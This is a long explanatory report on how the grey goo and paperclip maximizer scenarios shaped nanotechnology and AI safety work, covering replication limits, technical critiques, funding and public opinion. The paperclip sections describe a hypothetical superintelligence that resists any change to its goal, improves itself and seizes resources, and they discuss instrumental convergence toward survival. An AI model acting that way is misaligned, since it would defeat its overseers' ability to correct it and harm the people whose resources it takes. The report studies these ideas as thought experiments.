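# Grey Goo and the Paperclip Maximizer: How Catastrophe Scenarios Shaped Safety Work in Nanotechnology and AI

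## What are grey goo and the paperclip maximizer?

Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer are two imagined ways a new technology could end life on Earth. In the grey goo scenario, microscopic machines copy themselves uncontrollably and consume living matter as they multiply. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published it in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The paperclip maximizer is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the planet into paperclip factories. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in an academic paper in 2003.

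Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer were both hypothetical when first described, and the technology behind grey goo still does not exist. Both scenarios became better known than the arguments around them. Drexler came to believe that grey goo had damaged the field he hoped to found. People who work on AI still disagree about whether stories about machines causing human extinction help prevent it.

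### Drexler's replicators

*Engines of Creation* mostly describes the benefits Drexler expected from molecular manufacturing, a later name for his proposal to build products atom by atom with nanoscale machines. The central device was the assembler, a hypothetical machine that could put atoms together in almost any arrangement that physics allows. Drexler thought people could use assemblers to make medical robots that clear blocked capillaries, or scrubbers that take pollutants out of the air. But an assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so one assembler could in principle build another. A machine that can build a working copy of itself is a replicator, and replicators double in number with every round of copying for as long as their raw material lasts.

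In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler imagined replicators loose in nature and competing with living things. Artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, could crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that no animal could eat. Artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler wrote that such replicators could be impossible to stop if people had made no preparation, a condition that retellings tend to omit. The preferred name in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical book that quotes the passage, is "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

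Drexler used the name "grey goo" to make the point that a thing can win an evolutionary contest and still be worth nothing to anyone, not to describe colour or texture. *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo* (2025), a blog essay on the legacy of Drexler's book, quotes the explanation that replicators able to obliterate life "might be less inspiring than a single species of ...". The book gave the idea two paragraphs and a note, and *Omni* magazine brought it to a mass readership in November 1986. Drexler had assumed that engineers would already have built machines able to feed and copy themselves in the open, but in many popular versions ordinary nanomachines gain that ability by accident.

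Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained why *Engines of Creation*, a book meant to win people over, included the grey goo scenario. Drexler had feared that readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer or an end to dependence on oil, that they would ignore the risks, and so sketched a worst case for them to weigh alongside the promises. Drexler was recalling this eighteen years later, with a reputation by then closely tied to the phrase "grey goo", but the explanation fits the book, and at least one reviewer read the chapter that way. Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, counted Drexler's openness about the dangers as a reason not to dismiss the book as fantasy, and drew the lesson that people who cannot slow technical change should get better at foreseeing where it leads.

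By 2004 Drexler was trying to draw attention away from grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had written a paper arguing that machines that do not copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing, so nobody would have an incentive to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator requires. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), blamed talk of goo for fears that had "long hampered rational public debate about nanotechnology". Drexler still held that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he regretted how he had presented them. He would have picked a duller name (he suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication") and introduced the image of a desktop factory sooner, describing a bulky box with a fan and rubber feet instead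 of swarming nanobugs. He now thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with such factories in a world of economic and strategic competition.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The paperclip maximizer also began as a brief passage, a few sentences in Bostrom's six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Neither a corporation nor a chess computer, however strong, meets this definition.

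Bostrom first mentioned paperclips in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity for ever, or it might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom described how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing its goals, and the machine starts converting "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

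The paper also describes two other failures, which hardly anyone repeats. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Or it might bring about a false utopia, a world that people today would judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom called the false utopia the subtler outcome, and it is also much harder to depict.

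According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom later explained that he meant the example to expose a habit of picturing intelligent machines as very clever people. His machine has no ill will, and no villain programs it to conquer the world, as readers of science fiction would expect. In Chen's retelling, it begins by collecting paperclips, then improves its own software because a smarter machine would get more of them, and goes on to buy them, steal them and perhaps turn the whole Earth into a factory. This step from a harmless goal to harmful means illustrates what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

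The best-known short version of the paperclip scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who had mentioned a paperclip maximizer on an internet mailing list in March 2003. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), he said the maximizer "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use for paperclips. The other participant, a blogger, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found several of Yudkowsky's more abstract statements too "jargony" to agree or disagree with. The paperclip example may have caught on partly because it is more concrete.

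LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site most closely associated with Yudkowsky, says paperclips were chosen because they carry little emotional weight and nobody was likely to build such a machine. The example would therefore not start an argument about whether the goal was a good one, as curing cancer might. According to the same entry, many people took the story to be about an AI that is carelessly told to make paperclips and does so. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose designers give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on an aim that looks arbitrary to humans. The entry now uses molecule-sized "squiggles" in place of paperclips.

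The two readings imply different research problems. If the danger is badly written goals, researchers need to write better ones, but if an AI can end up with a goal that nobody gave it, better instructions will not be enough, and researchers also have to find out what goal the system is pursuing. Bostrom's text, in which programmers make a mistake in the goal system, is closer to the first reading than to Yudkowsky's. The scenario therefore had at least two meanings almost from the start, and anyone who asks whether it led researchers to the right problems has to say which version they mean.

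Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer both destroy without malice, by turning matter people need into something of no value to them. Drexler and Bostrom also both wanted the technology they were warning about. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people created superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly so that it would arrive before advanced nanotechnology and protect people from the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. His paper cites *Engines of Creation* on what molecular manufacturing could do.

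The two scenarios differ in how engineers could prevent them. Grey goo requires machines that can copy themselves and live off the natural environment. These machines need not be intelligent, and a designer can choose not to build them. The paperclip scenario has no comparable component that a designer could leave out. Bostrom proposed giving the machine a friendly goal from the beginning, but his paper left open what friendliness should mean and how anyone would implement it.

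### Whom a scenario can affect

Nanotechnology and AI are each too broad for a story to have helped or harmed the whole field. The usual definition of nanotechnology comes from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US programme, announced in 2000, that coordinates federal funding for the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has looked into the subject, notes that this definition covers things as different as carbon nanotubes, structures folded from DNA and the microscopes that image single atoms. None of these is molecular manufacturing, because none lets anyone program the construction of large objects from the atoms up.

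This report therefore distinguishes three groups. Advocates of molecular manufacturing, always few, proposed the machines that would have to exist before grey goo could. Nanomaterials scientists work on particles and materials with structure between 1 and 100 nanometres, which leads to products such as stain-resistant fabrics. They had no replicators and no plans to build any, but their field and molecular manufacturing were both called nanotechnology. A third group studies the risks of nanotechnology, from the toxicity of small particles to ethical and social effects.

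In 2004, Drexler complained that he had not expected the word "nanotechnology" to spread to a range of "almost unrelated research fields", or people in those fields to deny that his original ideas were scientifically sound because they were anxious to distance themselves from grey goo. If he is right, the grey goo story could have hurt molecular manufacturing while leaving nanomaterials unharmed, or even helped nanomaterials researchers by giving them eccentric ideas to disown. A single figure for "nanotechnology funding" would hide both effects. The story could also have helped or hurt risk researchers, since public alarm can persuade a government to pay for safety studies but can also focus discussion on the wrong hazard.

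In AI, the groups are the companies that build and sell the systems, the researchers who work on catastrophic risk, and those who study present harms, such as biased automated decisions or intrusive surveillance. The groups overlap more here, because AI companies employ many of the people who study catastrophe. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) still listed paperclip factories, alongside engineered disease and nuclear war, among researchers' warnings of how AI could wipe out humanity. It quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on an advisory council on risk at OpenAI. He called arguments for the worst cases "sci-fi" and said that they help the leading laboratories to recruit. Yet the same article described executives endorsing slower development for safety reasons, an outcome that a company would be unlikely to want from a recruiting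 aid. It also mentioned Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development there and at its competitors, and who wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. A vivid story may help the industry attract talent and appear important, but it may also lead to regulation. For people who study present harms, the obvious worry is that catastrophe scenarios compete with their work for attention, though they could also benefit from laws that fear of catastrophe helped to pass.

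### Four effects, and the trouble with proving them

A catastrophe scenario can affect the attention each of these groups gets, its money, its standing and its choice of research problems. Attention is how much the public, the press and officials notice a subject, and what they think it is about. Money means grants, investment and public programmes. Standing is whether other scientists take the work seriously, which depends partly on what sociologists call boundary work, the ways scientists mark some people and ideas as inside their field and others as outside. The choice of research problems is which questions people take up, and which they leave alone because they aren't part of the story.

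The four effects need not occur together. A field can be famous but poorly funded, for example, or well funded but slightly ridiculous. In his 2004 article, Drexler alleges at least three of them, claiming that swarms of nanobugs came to dominate public perception (attention), that scientists denied the original concepts (standing), and that both research and debate turned away from more pressing issues (choice of problems). He offers no measurements for any of them, and he had an obvious interest in the diagnosis, because an unlucky phrase is a kinder explanation for his programme's lack of success than a flaw in the programme itself.

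The central idea of molecular nanotechnology may also have been flawed, and a field can stall for that reason, whatever story people attach to it. If a funding agency turned down every proposal to build an assembler, its budget would look the same whether the reviewers were put off by grey goo or thought that nobody had shown how to put reactive atoms where the design needs them. The technical doubts were certainly real, and at least one had nothing to do with grey goo. In the discussion under *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, one participant approved of Drexler's decision to concentrate on diamond surfaces in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, but complained that the book did not go into enough detail even on diamond, let alone on other materials.

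When Terence Monmaney reviewed *Engines of Creation* for the *New York Times* in August 1986, he compared Drexler's confidence with the old forecast that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. This was three months before *Omni* brought grey goo to a mass readership. Doubt about nanotechnology's promises predated the popular fear of grey goo, so the fear cannot have caused all of it. The fear may have increased the doubt, but we can't tell by how much from one review.

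The influence of the threat is also hard to separate from that of the promise, because in each case both come from the same supposed ability. Self-copying would have made assemblers cheap and plentiful, but also dangerous. The superintelligence that Bostrom hoped would end disease and poverty has the same powers as the one that makes paperclips. People who gave money or a career to either field after meeting these ideas may have been moved by hope, fear or both, and usually left no record of which. Better evidence comes from the reasons that funders and legislators wrote down when they made a decision, from comparisons between groups that faced the same technical obstacles but not the same story, and from experiments in which only some people see a vivid warning. Experiments separate causes most cleanly, but they measure what people say shortly after reading a text, not how funders set research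 budgets.

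## Could grey goo happen?

No known law of physics rules out grey goo, but nobody can yet build the machines it requires. Drexler argues that it could not happen by accident because someone would have to design it. The fear grew out of a calculation in *Engines of Creation* that is arithmetically correct but relies on many assumptions.

### Thirty-six doublings

In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler asked readers to imagine one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. He allowed about a million atoms for each robot arm and 100 million for a simple computer. He estimated fewer than 150 million atoms for the whole machine, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme handles molecules, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

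A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours if it worked alone. But every copy also copies itself, so the population would double 36 times, reaching 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. If the machines were made of carbon, they would together weigh little more than a milligram after ten hours. They would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh all the carbon in living things on Earth after a little over 29 hours.

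Drexler noted in the same passage that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions, but the calculation assumes that all three are unlimited, that the machines never overheat and that every copy works. Copying errors alone could greatly reduce the total. If an arm misplaced one atom in a billion, and one misplaced atom ruined a copy, only about 37% of copies would work. Each round would then multiply the population by 1.37 instead of 2, and ten hours would yield about 79,000 machines, even if working machines never wore out. A design that tolerated or repaired faults would multiply faster.

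### Why fast replicators are easier to notice

Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to quantify the other limits. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he examined how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere and how soon anyone would notice. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Unchecked, such replicators could turn all the carbon in the biosphere into copies of themselves in a little over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single release, but only 40 minutes if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance would therefore offer hardly any protection against an attack, though it would offer some against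 an accident.

A shortage of raw materials would slow the replicators further. Living matter is the best source, because it supplies both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock has little of either. But the nanomachine designs of the time were up to 8% sulphur by weight, and the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. Gathering enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, though a designer might avoid some shortages by choosing other elements.

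Waste heat is harder to design away. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of nanomachines would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can shed extra heat only by warming until it radiates more into space. For a given surface temperature, Freitas calculated how much more heat per second the planet could radiate than it receives from the sun. He then divided the heat from the last doubling, when the replicators convert the remaining half of the biosphere, by that surplus. This gave the shortest time the doubling could take without exceeding that temperature.

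| Average surface temperature | Warming | Shortest last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 4°C | about 20 months |
| 27°C | about 19°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | about 39°C | about 6 weeks |
| 100°C | about 92°C | about 12 days |

These times depend directly on the 100 megajoules. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At that figure, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. After billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

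Freitas's headline figure of about 20 months comes from the top row. It is for replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, then roughly the threshold for immediate detection. However, it covers only the last doubling. By a rule of thumb in the same paper, the whole heat-limited phase would take about twice as long, or more than three years.

Replicators give off a set amount of heat for each kilogram they build, so a given mass that copies itself ten times faster gives off ten times the heat and is easier to detect. Freitas applied this to replicators feeding on methane and carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea, where he thought existing instruments could detect about two trillion watts of extra heat. Machines that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would reach that level at about 20,000 tonnes, when they had consumed less than a billionth of the available carbon. Machines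 that took 100 seconds would reach it at 2,000 tonnes. Very slow replicators could escape thermal monitoring, but they would need many years, and plants might grow back as fast as the machines consumed them.

Noticing replicators while they are few may still leave little time to act. Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators that live in the air on carbon dioxide. By his estimate, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposed launching defensive machines that cannot copy themselves from a million sites to sweep the atmosphere with microscopic nets in about a day. Building these machines would take the same technology as building the replicators, so at best his calculation shows that a well-prepared civilisation with mature molecular manufacturing could cope. Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose essay in *Wired* that April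 was among the discussions Freitas was answering, objected that such a shield would itself be dangerous.

Freitas made three policy recommendations. The first was an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" experiments in non-biological hardware, by which he meant autonomous machines that forage and copy themselves. Software simulations could continue. The second was continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite to look for unexplained hot spots. The third was a long-term research programme on defences, including ways to tell friendly nanomachines from hostile ones. He did not call for a halt to molecular manufacturing. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Ralph Merkle argued that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences.

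### Factories instead of replicators

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler, argued that nobody needs free-living replicators, so banning them would have few drawbacks. It proposed a desktop factory whose machinery is fixed in place and passes parts along, as on a production line. People supply the factory with prepared chemicals, power and instructions. It cannot move about, feed on natural materials or evolve through small mutations.

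The word "exponential" stayed in the title because one factory could still make another. Open Philanthropy notes that Drexler's *Nanosystems* proposed production systems that could double their own capacity in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Capacity can therefore still grow exponentially, but each doubling requires someone to supply more feedstock and power. If a factory of this design malfunctions, it stops or makes faulty goods, and it has no means of spreading into the environment.

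To turn the factory's products into grey goo, someone would have to add everything that Phoenix and Drexler left out, including the ability to digest many kinds of living tissue and to survive outdoors. They wanted governments to prohibit this, although they expected that anyone who did it would gain little. Deliberate misuse remains possible, and according to Open Philanthropy, Phoenix has argued that someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually, though he and Drexler both expect other dangers to arrive sooner. Their argument that grey goo is unlikely to happen by accident seems strong, but it doesn't show whether the factory itself would work.

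### Hard machines in wet surroundings

The physicist Richard Jones doubted that grey goo would happen, at least in the form Drexler proposed. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he explained why pictures of tiny submarines in the bloodstream look absurd to physicists. At that scale, viscosity matters far more than momentum. Water molecules constantly hit the submarine from every direction (Brownian motion), and its own parts flex at random. Surface forces are so strong that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Cells have soft parts that make use of the jostling and stickiness, whereas Drexler's cogs and bearings would have to work in spite of them.

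Jones called Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results" of the routes to advanced nanomachines, but he did not think it broke any physical law. The chemist Richard Smalley was harsher. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), his answer to how soon such robots would arrive was "never". The difference was easily lost, as when the contents page for Jones's 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum* stated that medical nanobots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out that the article's own subtitle did not make this claim.

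Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He asked whether small, oddly shaped pieces of diamond would keep their shape, since some small diamond clusters grow a graphite-like skin. He asked how parts could fit together when heat makes both the parts and their mountings wobble. He also worried about friction, because the estimates in *Nanosystems* had come out much too low where simulations allowed a comparison. Drexler's motor existed only in outline, and nobody had a concrete route from existing laboratory tools to the finished machines. The machines would also need an extremely clean vacuum inside while taking in molecules from outside.

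The last of these problems is much worse for grey goo than for a desktop factory, which could run on purified chemicals in a sealed, chilled box. A free-living replicator would have to take in leaves, soil and rainwater while keeping out every stray molecule of oxygen and water. Advocates of molecular manufacturing often cite the pumps in cell membranes as proof that molecules can be sorted, but Jones replied that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they let some wrong molecules through.

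In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on LessWrong, an advocate responded to Jones on thermal noise by pointing out that scanning-probe microscopes had positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. Heat therefore need not prevent precise positioning, but a microscope's tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument, and a free-floating replicator would have no such support. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration welcomed Jones's critique and keeps its own long list of unsolved technical problems.

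Jones's case against grey goo in particular rests on evolution. Runaway replicators would have to outcompete organisms that have adapted to the nanoscale for billions of years, and he thought engineers could not build such replicators within 20 years, and probably not for long after that. He admitted that evolution may not always find the best solution, but said he would be very surprised if people could do better. He was right about the 20 years, which have now passed, but whether grey goo could ever happen is less clear. A replicator might not need a better design to spread, just as an invasive species can overrun an island without being better designed than the species it displaces, if nothing there eats it.

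### What experimenters can build in 2026

Progress on Jones's list was slow. In a later interview, Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he said that simulation software had helped with the first three problems until about 2008, and that he knew of no progress on the motor or the vacuum. There has since been progress on finding a route. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle among their authors, can now build very small structures by mechanosynthesis, pressing molecules together in chosen positions so that they form chemical bonds.

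In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) scattered tall, cage-shaped molecules over a silicon wafer. Each molecule carried a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. A silicon chip with a flat tip sat above the wafer, and the team removed two hydrogen atoms from the tip to leave a reactive spot. They stripped the iodine from one molecule, lined the molecule up with the spot and switched off the voltage. They then brought the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and took an image after each step. Eventually the carbon bonded to the chip and stayed there when the surfaces moved apart.

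The team used this method to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also attached new pairs to carbon already on the chip to make four-atom chains. Success rates ranged from 71 of 73 attempts for placing one pair beside another to 27 of 32 for the last step in building two neighbouring chains.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) describes using similar molecules to remove atoms as well as add them. On bare silicon, the team's first tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool, replacing a germanium atom in the cage with carbon and shortening the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though its true failure rate could still be nearly 2%. The team used it to carve out structures about ten atoms in size.

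The carbon work took place at 4 kelvin and the silicon work at up to 77 kelvin, all in a vacuum. Drexler's replicator would need a billion atoms, placed at a million per second. At a 97% success rate, a run of 100 placements would be perfect about one time in twenty, unless the machine could find and fix its mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a simple repair by picking up a stray silicon atom. But chemists still make the tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, each molecule delivers its carbon once before the operators move to a fresh one, and no tool has built another tool. The experiments show that people can do chemistry by positioning atoms and molecules, which some critics had doubted, but they provide very little evidence about motors, factories or anything that could survive outdoors.

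Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible even in principle. In a review, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed agreed that dangerous capabilities were very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless there was a large secret project.

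### Weapons before goo

People who take molecular manufacturing seriously now worry about the dangers of factories that work as intended, a concern Drexler was already raising in 2004. Open Philanthropy's account of the risks begins with weapons. A factory that makes other factories from common chemicals could produce arms quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base, and engineers could build and test new designs much faster. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would be new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium, which would be much easier to make than they are now. States might race to get the technology first, and Phoenix suggested that one might use force to stop another from acquiring it. A small group with access to a factory could also arm itself. Even peaceful use could be disruptive, because very cheap goods from desktop factories would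 undercut existing manufacturers and their workers.

Nanotechnology would probably produce other dangers before grey goo. A mailing-list reply to Freitas in May 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, predicted that the first "nanoweapons" to matter in war would be diamond-based fighter jets, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, and that humanity would have to survive both before anyone could attack the biosphere. The reply added that Freitas could be right in every detail and there could still be no safe path to the technology.

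In the grey goo scenario, machines multiply against everyone's wishes, so the natural precautions are to ban replicators and watch for unexplained heat. Neither would stop a government from stockpiling drones. Preventing that calls for arms control and a way to check what small, easily hidden factories are making. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could limit each factory to a fixed range of products that excludes weapons. This might work for factories sold to the public, but a state that could build its own would have no reason to include the limit.

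## Did grey goo cost nanotechnology money or reputation?

Grey goo probably cost nanotechnology as a whole very little money. US federal funding more than tripled between 2000 and 2004, just as the scenario was becoming famous. But the advocates of molecular manufacturing did lose, mainly in reputation and access to the new federal programme, though they had other problems that might have held them back anyway.

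### How the picture spread

*Omni* introduced grey goo to a large readership in 1986, but nanotechnology remained a minority interest through the 1990s. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) counted at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000. But it found only 183 mentions of the word "nanotechnology" in 1999 in the popular newspapers and magazines in the Lexis-Nexis database, followed by 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003.

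Bennett and Sarewitz give roughly equal weight to two events in 2000. In January, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), and the major newspapers covered it widely. In April, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

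Drexler had treated runaway copying as a danger people could manage with enough preparation. Joy thought preparation would not be enough, and he called for "relinquishment", giving up some kinds of research altogether. He had helped build the computer industry, so critics could hardly call him a Luddite. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* both covered his essay.

Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about a nanotechnology catastrophe, became a bestseller in 2002. By July 2003, scientists were worrying that the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected genetically modified food. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) traced the new alarm to Crichton's novel. A 2003 speech on the subject by Prince Charles, then heir to the throne, prompted the British government to commission an expert study.

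*Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) examined how the *New York Times* and the London *Independent* covered nanotechnology from 1990 to 2003. Coverage of risks grew in the final year of that period, driven mainly by three sources: *Prey*, Prince Charles's speech and a report by the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign group. The ETC Group was mostly concerned with who would profit from nanotechnology and whether it would harm health or the environment, so even the coverage of risks was only partly about grey goo.

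Nanotechnology was still not a big story. In fourteen years the *New York Times* ran 110 articles that discussed it substantially, and the *Independent* ran 66. Bennett and Sarewitz counted every use of the word, and much of the coverage was about laboratory breakthroughs. They suspect that universities were promoting their nanotechnology research harder because there was now more money to compete for. The funding may therefore have caused some of the extra attention.

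### Did the money stop?

According to Bennett and Sarewitz, federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004. Annual totals alone can't show whether spending would have risen faster if nobody had heard of grey goo. The first NNI budget is a more direct test, because Congress was considering it when Joy's essay appeared.

The budget figures here come from *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of the campaign for the initiative. In March 1999 Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation official who led the campaign, presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million for the 2001 fiscal year. Joy's essay came out in April 2000. At the end of that summer Roco's committee formally requested $495 million, and in the autumn Congress approved about $465 million, 72% more than the year before. Even if Joy's essay caused the whole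 shortfall, which is unlikely, it cost the programme only about 6% of its request.

McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's warnings influenced the debate in Congress. The senators who controlled the money had more ordinary doubts. Christopher Bond, who chaired the subcommittee, wondered whether the National Science Foundation could manage such a rapid increase, and Barbara Mikulski wanted a long-term plan. Bond did mention the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food at a hearing in May 2000, and supporters of the initiative could easily imagine nanotechnology provoking the same reaction. But industry, especially the semiconductor companies, lobbied for the programme, and by the summer it had support from both parties.

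The increases continued under George W. Bush. On 3 December 2003 he signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised another $3.7 billion over four years and included provisions on ethics and society. Some accounts confuse the Act with the initiative, which was almost four years old by then.

Drexler's ideas may have helped to raise the money. He testified before Al Gore's Senate subcommittee in 1992, and McCray regards him and his allies as the vanguard who brought nanotechnology to policymakers' attention. In 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be one of the initiative's main advocates in the White House, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler. Some politicians even welcomed self-replication. In November 2003 Representative Michael Burgess looked forward to a move "from an age of miniaturization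 to an age of self-replication", as quoted in The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society. According to the article, politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and would not have spent billions on stain-resistant trousers.

That seems to give Drexler too much credit. Supporters of the initiative also warned Congress that Japan and Europe would get ahead, a familiar argument for spending on science, and promised grants to researchers across the country. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) pointed out that Britain had started a national nanotechnology programme in 1988. Jones, a physicist, had raised the most detailed technical doubts about Drexler's machines, but he still thought it a serious mistake to write Drexler out of the history, as some popular accounts had done.

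### What the public thought

Surveys from these years showed little sign of the backlash that scientists feared. Gaskell and colleagues compared two surveys: interviews with about 15,000 Europeans in September and October 2002, and a telephone survey of about 850 Americans that ended in February 2003. Both groups answered the same question about how nanotechnology would affect their way of life over the next 20 years.

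| Answer | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Will improve it | 50% | 29% |
| No effect | 12% | 12% |
| Will make it worse | 4% | 6% |
| Don't know | 35% | 53% |

Few people knew much about nanotechnology, so Gaskell and colleagues took the answers as a guide to how people felt about new technology in general. Americans tended to give it the benefit of the doubt, while Europeans preferred to wait and see. The European interviews also took place before Prince Charles's speech.

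*Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004) reported a later American survey that asked about nanobots directly. It was a telephone survey of 1,536 adults, according to *Nanotechnology and the Public*, Multimedia Research's review of the early polls. About 70% were at least somewhat hopeful about nanotechnology. Respondents also chose which of five risks it was most important to avoid. According to Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology*, 32% chose loss of privacy, 24% an arms race, 19% nanoparticles building up in the body and 14% job losses. The uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots came last, with 12%.

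The 12% does not show how many people feared nanobots, because someone who chose privacy might have feared them too. Neither survey measured opinion before Joy's essay, so support may have fallen from a higher level undetected. Still, twice as many people chose an arms race as nanobots, which put respondents closer to Drexler's own view of the dangers in 2004 than to the scenario he was famous for.

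### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley nevertheless took the threat of a backlash seriously. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. He had become interested in nanotechnology in 1991 by reading *Engines of Creation*, and his testimony in 1999 had helped persuade Congress to support the initiative. In 2001, he argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's assemblers were impossible.

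Smalley made two objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. First, he argued that the atoms in a chemical reaction all affect one another, so an assembler would need many arms to control them at once. These arms would be made of atoms themselves and would be too fat to fit into the space. Second, he argued that atoms would stick to the arms and not come off in the right place.

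Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it in December with three further letters. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the exchange as a debate between two of the field's biggest advocates. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for picking up single atoms. His assemblers would hold a reactive molecule in the right position and let it react. The molecule's other atoms would stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing would have to hold them. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells.

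Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked how a nanobot would obtain enzymes and replace damaged ones. He also pointed out that enzymes work in water, so living things can make wood and bone but not silicon crystals or steel. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because chemists had missed it for centuries.

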